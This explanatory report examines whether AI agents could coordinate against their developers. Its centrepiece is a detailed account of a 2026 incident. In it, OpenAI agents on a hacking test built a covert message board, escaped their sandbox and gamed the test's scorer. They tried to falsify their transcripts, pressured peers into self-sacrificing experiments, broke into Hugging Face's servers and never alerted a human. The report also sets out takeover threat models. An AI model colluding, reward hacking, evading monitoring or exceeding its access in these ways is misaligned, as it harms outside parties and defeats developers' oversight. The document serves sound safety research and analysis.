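# Whether AI systems could coordinate against their developers, and what that means for planning against catastrophe

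## What the claim says and what would have to be true

AI safety researchers have long worried that AI systems might act together against the companies that build them. A large AI company can run tens of thousands of copies of a system at once, and no person reviews everything they do. If the copies pursued aims that the company never intended, they might help one another get around its safeguards. In the worst case, they might escape the company's control entirely and take power from humanity.

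The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, AI systems leave a company's control, or take over its operations from inside, and then jointly overpower people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes a recent version in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). It starts with a rogue deployment, in which a hidden group of AI agents runs on the developer's own computers without its knowledge or control. The agents draw newer and more capable systems into the group and weaken the monitoring that might find it. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls how it develops its next systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend on those systems too. The sequence ends in a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people that people cannot reverse. The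 later steps are conjecture, and Cotra calls them plausible rather than proven.

The weak form requires only that agents help each other do something their developer has forbidden. This has already happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dispute is now about the strong form and how close the weak form comes to it.

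### Models, agents and training by reward

A model is a trained AI system, and its developer is the company that trains it and runs or sells it. A model is defined by its weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy the model like any other software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that this lets a developer spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running copies.

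An agent is one running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and a web browser. Two agents running the same model have identical weights, but each has its own task and its own record of what it has done. Neither has information about the other unless something carries it between them.

Developers shape these models partly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain the procedure in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophers' review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. The system attempts a task without instructions from the designers on how to do it, and receives a reward signal that measures how well it did. The training process then adjusts the system to do better next time. After enough rounds the system can be very skilled, but the process strengthens whatever earned the reward, including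 behaviour that the designers never had in mind. In one boat-racing game, the designers rewarded a system for points, and it steered in circles, collecting points repeatedly, instead of winning the race.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Today's agents often get their reward from a scorer, an automated program that decides whether an agent has passed. Most hacks are mundane, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes typical cases in which an agent finds the answer on a public website or in the saved history of a piece of code. It also says that hacks have grown more complex as models have become more capable.

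A system can also learn a bad habit from a sensible reward. Bales and colleagues mention a system trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up in places with no monsters.

An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. An agent that breaks into another company's server to pass a test is misaligned even though its developer gave it the goal. A misaligned agent need not be conscious or bear anyone ill will.

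Since agents can run code, developers usually confine them during training and testing to a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what they can run and reach. Isolation is rarely total, because agents need some software to do their work. OpenAI let its agents install software packages from an internal store, and in 2026 they used that store to reach the internet. An escape here means an AI system coming to run or act outside the computers its developer controls. This includes an agent that reaches other people's machines over the internet while still running on its developer's computers, and a model whose weights end up on someone else's hardware. Losing the weights is far worse, because the developer can't switch off the copy.

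### Coordination, collusion and correlated failure

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to each other's to reach a result together, whether or not they exchange messages. For example, people on an escalator stand on one side so that those in a hurry can pass on the other, mostly without speaking. Coordination isn't sinister in itself, and developers want a lot of it from AI. OpenAI trains some agents to hand parts of a job to other agents and communicate with them about it.

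Collusion is coordination between AI systems against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Two night guards hired to check on each other would be colluding if they signed each other's log sheets and both went to sleep. Something similar could happen to AI developers, who increasingly use one AI system to watch another. Hammond and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean unwanted cooperation in competitive settings, such as a market where rival sellers ought to undercut each other. They distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together.

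In a correlated failure, many systems go wrong in the same way at the same time without coordinating, because their failures share a cause. If thirty pupils hand in the same wrong answer because their textbook has a misprint, a teacher who has not seen the book will suspect copying. For AI agents, the shared cause is their weights and training. If training has left a model with a habit of hunting for answer keys, ten thousand copies of it will each do so independently.

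Correlated failure can easily be mistaken for collusion if you see only the results, but the two need different remedies. Cutting communication between agents stops any collusion that depends on messages, but it does nothing about ten thousand copies with the same flaw. Using a different model as the checker helps against a shared flaw, but it helps against collusion only if the checker has no reason of its own to join in.

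Correlated failure can also create the conditions for collusion. According to METR's reconstruction of events in July 2026, many agents with impossible tasks started looking for a way to cheat and noticed other agents while doing so. Before any of them sent a message, they already had the same problem and were considering the same kind of solution.

### Six conditions

The strong form depends on six conditions, which the table sets beside what the weak form needs.

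| Condition | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Many capable agents | Enough copies, with enough skill, to rival the people who would oppose them | Two agents that can use a computer well |
| Misaligned aims | Aims that conflict with people's interests and outlast a single task | Readiness to use forbidden means on one task |
| A way to coordinate | A channel, or matching behaviour without one, that survives attempts to shut it down | Any shared place to leave a note |
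| A common aim, or a bargain that holds | Cooperation that lasts while the stakes rise and some agents could gain by breaking ranks | A common interest for a few hours |
| A way out of control | An escape, or a rogue deployment that the developer cannot find or remove | Not needed |
| Enough power | The means to prevail before people respond | Not needed |

Two agents that break the rules by swapping test answers inside their sandboxes satisfy the weak form. They don't need a plan that goes beyond the test, a way out of their sandboxes, or the ability to overpower anyone. An instance of the weak form, however alarming, is therefore direct evidence about at most the first four conditions, and often only about the thin versions of them in the right-hand column. The July 2026 agents did more than the weak form requires, since they also reached computers outside OpenAI.

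The strong form of the claim is most demanding about power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes one of the most careful cases for worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), but he insists that moving from seeking power to getting and keeping it is hard, especially on a large scale. A group of AI systems would need computing resources, money and some degree of secrecy, and its success would depend as much on the opposition as on its own ability. By the time such systems exist, people will probably have better defences than they had in 2021, including some that use AI. Because software is easy to copy, systems that are capable but not brilliant might still gain a lot of power together through their numbers, which Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity". But that holds only if the systems cooperate, so this route to power depends on the third and fourth conditions as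 well as the first.

### What a chain does to the odds

If every condition has to hold, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

No factor can exceed 1, so each further condition lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Giving every link 80% yields 26%. Carlsmith used this method for a broader argument, about any catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He lists coordination among the things that could help AI systems gain power, but none of the six premises is specifically about it, so his figure doesn't measure how likely coordination is.

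The word "given" in the formula is easy to overlook, but ignoring it can change the result substantially. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a developer's training method has a deep flaw. With the flaw, two of the links, misaligned aims and a common aim, each have a 90% chance of holding. Without it, each has a 5% chance, and the links are otherwise independent. Averaged over both cases, each link has a 22% chance. Multiplying 22% by 22% gives about 5%, but the true chance that both hold is about 16%, more than three times as high. This is because learning that the agents' aims are misaligned makes the flaw much more likely, which raises the chance of a common aim from 22% to about 75%.

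Forecasters make this mistake with real events. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump cleared the first four. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Whatever helped Trump clear the early hurdles was likely to help him clear the later ones, and that is hard to allow for in advance, when clearing the early ones is only a hypothesis. Yudkowsky adds that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He recommends abandoning the method. Carlsmith knew the criticism and lists the same biases, but keeps the method because a single-step forecast can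 hide how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith seems right about this, as long as each factor's probability is conditional on the earlier ones.

For AI agents, some shared causes are easy to identify. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy has a fault in its aims, the others probably do too. Skill at breaking into computers helps agents coordinate, escape and gain power. In 2026, the agents used OpenAI's package store both as a message board and as a way to reach the internet. But meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A large group is harder to hide than a small one, and an early incident may lead developers to close the channel that later agents would have used.

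The product also covers only one route to takeover, so a low estimate for coordinated takeover doesn't imply a low estimate for takeover overall. People could lose power to AI systems that never cooperate with each other. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it and humans constantly compete with each other. A single system far more capable than people might not need allies, and people might simply hand over control because the systems are useful.

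### How the claim changed

The fear of machines taking control is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing voiced it around 1951. For most of the time since, writers took for granted that the machines would coordinate. The engineer Eric Drexler objected. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) reprints an argument from his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that developers can readily prevent collusion by using diverse systems with limited contact. He traces the idea to a conversation with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky around 1990.

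Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the assumption explicit in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asked readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept building AI systems that "coordinate with each other" to overthrow humanity, and then calculated whether the systems could win by numbers alone. He left the question of why they would do it for another time. That was a fair way to isolate one part of the problem, but he did not address how likely the coordination was. By 2025, Hammond and colleagues were treating collusion as a research subject of its own, with experiments to draw on.

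The OpenAI case was one of several incidents in 2026. Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real-world systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Such cases do not necessarily count as coordination, because an agent can break out of its limits alone. The July attack does count, and it involved far more agents than any other known case.

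## How 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two reports of 26 August 2026, OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation and an independent report from METR. Two METR researchers wrote the independent report with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI's report focuses on the break-ins and METR's on how the agents behaved. The two reports mostly agree where they overlap.

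### The test the agents were taking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it got in. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such tests to find out how much damage the model could do, so it switches off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

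From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each in its own sandbox with no internet access. Some had budgets large enough to keep working for days. All the sandboxes got their software from the same package store, which did not separate its users' activity, so an agent that looked around in it could find traces of the others.

Many of the tasks unintentionally had no solution. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning.

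About 95% of the agents ran what OpenAI calls its internal research model, an unreleased model that it had trained to be persistent and work well with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

### Where the numbers come from

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR sampled messages about the attack and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, which METR used for its main figures.

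| Figure | How the investigators got it |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | OpenAI searched the test's transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location. The search found 1,074 agents running the internal research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI copied the board's 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which METR's software pieced together. |
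| About 1,300 transcripts | METR combined the results of OpenAI's search with the earlier, partly overlapping set. |
| About 700 agents in the attack | An AI model checked every transcript for actions that served the attack. |
| Over 90% of 533 agents | METR took the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and counted those that joined in. |

To check the final set, METR picked 100 messages at random. It traced 93 of them to the exact action that posted them, and nearly all the others to an agent whose transcript it had.

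The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the judgements about why agents acted as they did. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so METR left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught these agents making mistakes but not lying, though it is not confident that it would have noticed lies. It also suspects that they overstated how impressive and well coordinated the group they were studying was. OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, 26 June to 13 July, so the only detailed account of what happened before and after comes from OpenAI.

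### From the first note to the July outage

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first note. It needed a protein database file that it could not reach and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, so it left a note in the package store asking whoever read it to upload the file. The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI explains that it had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

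By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board, but the training runs continued. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. One of them, whose transcript METR later read, expressed surprise that agents with different tasks were using a bulletin board to help each other.

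A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after agents had scanned OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. Security staff then discovered the agents' administrator access, closed the route the agents had used, and built a new store, which erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know what the messages meant, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it a week earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

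### The board comes back

On the afternoon of 8 July (all times are UTC), agents found a different way to leave messages in the new store. At about 23:00, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task set up the board that most of the others later used. The agent did not know that an earlier board existed. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag, and it posted a short request for ideas.

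Other agents soon found the message and worked out how to reply. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. METR counts 53 agents and 1,188 messages in the first three hours.

According to a short summary by Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. They had figured out how the test generates its flags, so each agent could calculate its own without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have stopped there, submitted their flags and passed.

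But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and from it they came to believe that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They began to call an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify the agent. From then on, the agents on the board worked mostly on making a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their own records or interfere with the scorer.

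### Handing over and sharing out the work

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, so it put its findings and unfinished projects in a file and posted it in pieces. The new agent read the file, noted which checks it could now skip, and decided to thank its predecessor. The hand-over meant that the research could continue even if PHASEONE10841 stopped running.

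The successor became the most important organiser in the days before the attack. It reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. It was influential but not in command, since other agents sent about 90% of the assignments.

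The agents shared information far more often than they gave orders. Between 7 and 13 July, they posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 6,700 results, but only 3,800 messages that METR classes as coordination. A few agents traded favours by agreeing to run processes for each other. Far more often, agents shared what they had found without asking for anything in return. METR looked for agents that used others' work while contributing only to their own task, and did not notice any.

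### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

As the board grew, its main list became too long to use comfortably. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a separate folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently. An agent with the same task began leaving messages there, and others later copied the arrangement. METR counts about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

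Agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could claim a file or project, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post GO to let them proceed. An agent planning something risky could announce it and give others time to post a VETO.

In one case, these rules worked much as they might in a well-run office. A team had placed a replacement target program in the store, and only one agent, the owner, was allowed to write to it. The program disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but held off while it considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the program missing. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

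The rules depended on agents knowing who was writing, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures. At least 19 agents published keys that others could use to check that later messages under the same name came from the same author, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. Signatures help only if readers check them, and METR found one agent that appeared to act on a signed message without checking.

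### Agents that risked their own task

The group could answer some of its questions only if an agent was willing to fail in order to test them. METR calls these tests "self-risking experiments".

Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its sandbox had crashed and restarted, and that its target program seemed to be running again. This interested the agents that were trying to replace target programs, because a restart might load the replacement. The agent asked if anyone knew how to cause a restart on purpose. Another agent, 62370, urged agent 53927 to volunteer. It told 53927 to back up its work, announce exactly what it would do, and then risk what was left of its small budget while the others watched the board for news.

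Agent 53927 accepted and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents grew more worried, posting first that the damage was probably permanent, then that it was certainly permanent and nobody should repeat the test. METR found that Agent 53927's transcript ends right after the experiment. The group learned only that this method was dangerous, and agents became more careful about trying to force restarts.

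Later experiments were better organised. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to take part. Some recruiters pushed hard. One agent agreed to an experiment that was likely to ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the reluctant agent that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The reluctant agent noted a gut feeling against throwing its budget away, but decided to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it did.

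The most successful experiment took place on 11 July. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer at work. With help from several others, one agent left behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. The report contained the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. No agent could have learned this way alone, because it would have stopped running before the result arrived. The agent that first proposed the method set up its own version but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

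Most of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices had little budget left or believed that they were poisoned, so they expected to lose little. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." It was wrong about its prospects, because the scorer never checked transcripts and a poisoned agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

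### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the same search for clues. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board for a way in. The next morning, another agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while METR mentions two. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets. Some got access, while Hugging Face blocked others as bots.

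At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of others left their projects to join in, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort against Hugging Face before the breakthrough. The share soon passed 90%. Only 533 agents were established, so some of the 700 attackers must have arrived more recently.

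At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the attack's main coordinators, which assigned other agents to separate "lanes" of work. According to OpenAI, when this agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy out data, the others waited for its permission to continue. By then, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

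Within 13 hours of running that first command, the agents had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They used a sandbox they had hacked on 9 July as a base for the attack. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

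At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running. By early that day, none of the eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators was still active. METR does not know why, but suspects that a process outside the agents' control shut many of them down. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents collected more credentials and copied source code until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out.

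### Where coordination broke down

Agents often ignored the rules. OpenAI quotes a message in which one agent complained that another's programs on Hugging Face's servers kept blocking a shared queue, and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. One agent noticed that many others were breaking a HOLD but decided to respect it anyway.

They also undid each other's work. METR describes an agent that posted a HOLD on some shared files and scheduled a job that relied on them. The agent then discovered that someone had changed the files, so the job would run the wrong thing. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and hurried to restore the files and post a VETO.

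The veto rule could be a formality. One agent announced a risky step and promised to wait for objections, but it waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead when nobody objected.

Some of the group's theories were false. When sandboxes began to restart in waves, agents first blamed a shortage of memory, until others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Some then decided the waves came at regular intervals. One agent used this theory to tell a team when to prepare for the next wave, but its prediction was wrong. Two days later, another made a similar forecast and persuaded agents to rush their experiments, but no wave came then either. The successor hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs and assigned agents to look for a link, but they found none.

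On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop an experiment in falsifying records because the agents that had volunteered for it had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, though METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to make a cheat look legitimate. It had placed replacement programs in the store but never got a target to load one. It could falsify new entries in an agent's record, and at least 96 transcripts contain false entries. All the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. METR saw no sign that any agent had erased an old entry, which is what the poisoned agents wanted most. OpenAI judged that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

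The mistaken belief about the scorer may have lasted so long because of how the test was built. An agent that submitted its calculated flag and passed would have stopped running immediately, so it could not go back to the board and tell the others. More than a thousand agents could therefore share what they knew and still be unable to correct the mistake.

METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached. But METR cannot tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

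### Agents that refused

A few agents stayed out of the attack on ethical grounds. METR describes one that noticed another agent uploading malicious datasets, recognised this as an attack and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes two more that saw what agents on the board were doing and declined to join. One of them called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Fewer than 54 of the 533 established agents stayed out of the attack, probably only some of them on principle, since a small number of agents on the board kept working on their own tasks.

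Partial refusals show more clearly how weak the restraint was. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it saw serious ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another wanted to use an email account it had found in the hacked Modal sandbox to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), though both agents were using a hacked sandbox at the time.

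Pressure from other agents could also override an agent's reservations. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions did not cover harm to outside systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. METR concludes that ethical concerns rarely made much difference to what agents did, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

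### Nobody told a person

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or hacking, or considered doing so. It found none that tried and between three and six that considered it. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. For instance, an agent that found a private key in some logs posted an urgent request there to contain the problem.

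This is strong evidence that reporting was very rare, though not proof that it never happened. An AI model did the searching, and in another search the same model missed some of the falsified records. But OpenAI's account contains no report from an agent either, and the security alerts it describes all came from monitoring systems. A lack of means cannot fully explain the lack of known reports, because agents on the board had internet access by 9 July.

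After Hugging Face shut them out, agents carried on inside OpenAI's own network until an alert on 19 July ended the activity. That day, agents running a different unreleased model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator rights. Other agents took control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers.

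At 12:03, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store, and by 17:37 OpenAI's staff had begun to shut down the ExploitGym runs. They did not yet know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and OpenAI made its own role public a day later.

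## What the incident does and does not show

The two reports settled most of the facts, but people still disagree about what the incident shows. Some say that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly and that talk of rogue agents describes an engineering failure in human terms. Others see a warning about what groups of misaligned agents will do.

### Carelessness or a warning

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy and intent benefits OpenAI because it makes the models look unstoppable and excuses the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a "prompt loop", a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out.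 He argues that a company that chains thousands of these steps together without supervision should expect results far from what it wanted, and is to blame for the damage. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also blames the engineering. He would look first at the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them.

Many of the critics were reacting to one essay, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), which told the story as the history of three secret civilisations inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading" in a post quoted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). But Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that sandboxes need to improve greatly.

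OpenAI's own description is closer to the alarmed reading. It calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal post, writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full takeover.

A few people suspected a publicity stunt, an idea that a Swedish robotics professor raised in a newspaper interview. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects it in *Going rogue*, and the evidence supports him. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and METR later matched the messages on the board to the agents that had written them.

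### Whether the explanation needs intentions

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told the website Live Science that the models had not "gone rogue", because they "didn't develop their own agenda". Häggström accepts Buckley's facts but finds the conclusion misleading. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into paperclips without ever developing an agenda of its own. Scott Alexander used the same example in July in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and concluded that "that's how misalignment was always going to work".

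An AI can be dangerous without inventing its own goal. But the AI in the paperclip story would do anything to achieve its goal, and the incident doesn't show that the July agents would have done the same.

Seth's objection is broader. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes him saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". They do, in the sense that a chess program does, but no programmer wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face, and knowing that they are programs doesn't help anyone predict the attack.

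The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that describing AI agents in human terms helps predict their behaviour, whatever is going on inside them. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because this makes its behaviour easier to understand. For example, saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king is more helpful than saying that it is multiplying numbers.

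The July agents are a good test of this. They had flags that would have passed but did not submit them, and METR found that some even warned newcomers not to look at their own. This behavior makes sense given that they expected the scorer to check how they had got their flags. A commenter on Newport's post pointed out that this explanation is testable, since agents without that expectation should not have done many of the things these agents did.

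So the explanation needs something that works like beliefs and goals, but not feelings. Patel's descriptions of "brave comrades" and a "delighted" AI add nothing to it. The agents did write excited messages, but models learn to write from human text, so the messages are poor evidence that the agents felt excited. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell make human writing central to their account and object to the enthusiasts who see such agents as a coming machine god. Goedecke also starts from the fact that models learn from human text, but concludes that we should expect groups of agents to behave somewhat like groups of people.

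In *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy (2026) sets aside the argument about human terms. He recalls Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is made of many small processes, none of which can think. He asks whether groups of AI agents might develop abilities that nobody foresaw, which would be worth worrying about even if no agent has a mind.

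Khlaaf's concern about excuses is a separate matter. As Goedecke points out, OpenAI would still be to blame if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, and people could blame it without denying that the interns had intentions.

### What training had taught them

The economist Christian Catalini told Axios that there was "no evil intent" and that the agents were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. OpenAI's findings largely support him.

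OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, on a website that gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time that way. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its internal research model, it found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become more common overall, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data that other agents should not have had, had risen sharply.

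OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. It had given agents an official tool for working together, and some learned to improvise a channel when they did not have the tool. Newport now finds the communication "somewhat expected" for this reason. He had first described the July swarm as a routine arrangement in which one agent splits a job among helpers, but corrected himself after learning from METR's report that OpenAI had launched the agents separately and they had organised themselves.

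Catalini suggests that training, rather than evil intent, explains the incident. This is a better explanation, but it isn't reassuring, because every copy of a model shares the habits it learned in training.

### Whether the agents were acting against OpenAI

The agents were probably not trying to hide from their developer, even though falsifying records looks like a move against it. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% by looser criteria. In every case METR saw, their stated reason was to fool the automated scorer. The agents showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, where they often spelled out the whole plan, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. They also planned their work on a board that the developer's staff could read.

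There were exceptions, mostly aimed at outsiders. METR describes an agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it "isolated diagnostics". Another agent considered keeping a method off the message board, partly because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw it relied on. Agents also very often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, including OpenAI's own.

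Whether the agents coordinated against OpenAI depends on what "against" means. Neither investigation found agents that wanted to harm OpenAI or be free of it. But the agents broke through its network controls, took over its package store and tried to corrupt a test meant to measure how dangerous its models were. That still counts as collusion, because it went against OpenAI's interests. Alexander cites a distinction by the policy writer Samuel Hammond between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved but were not truly rogue.

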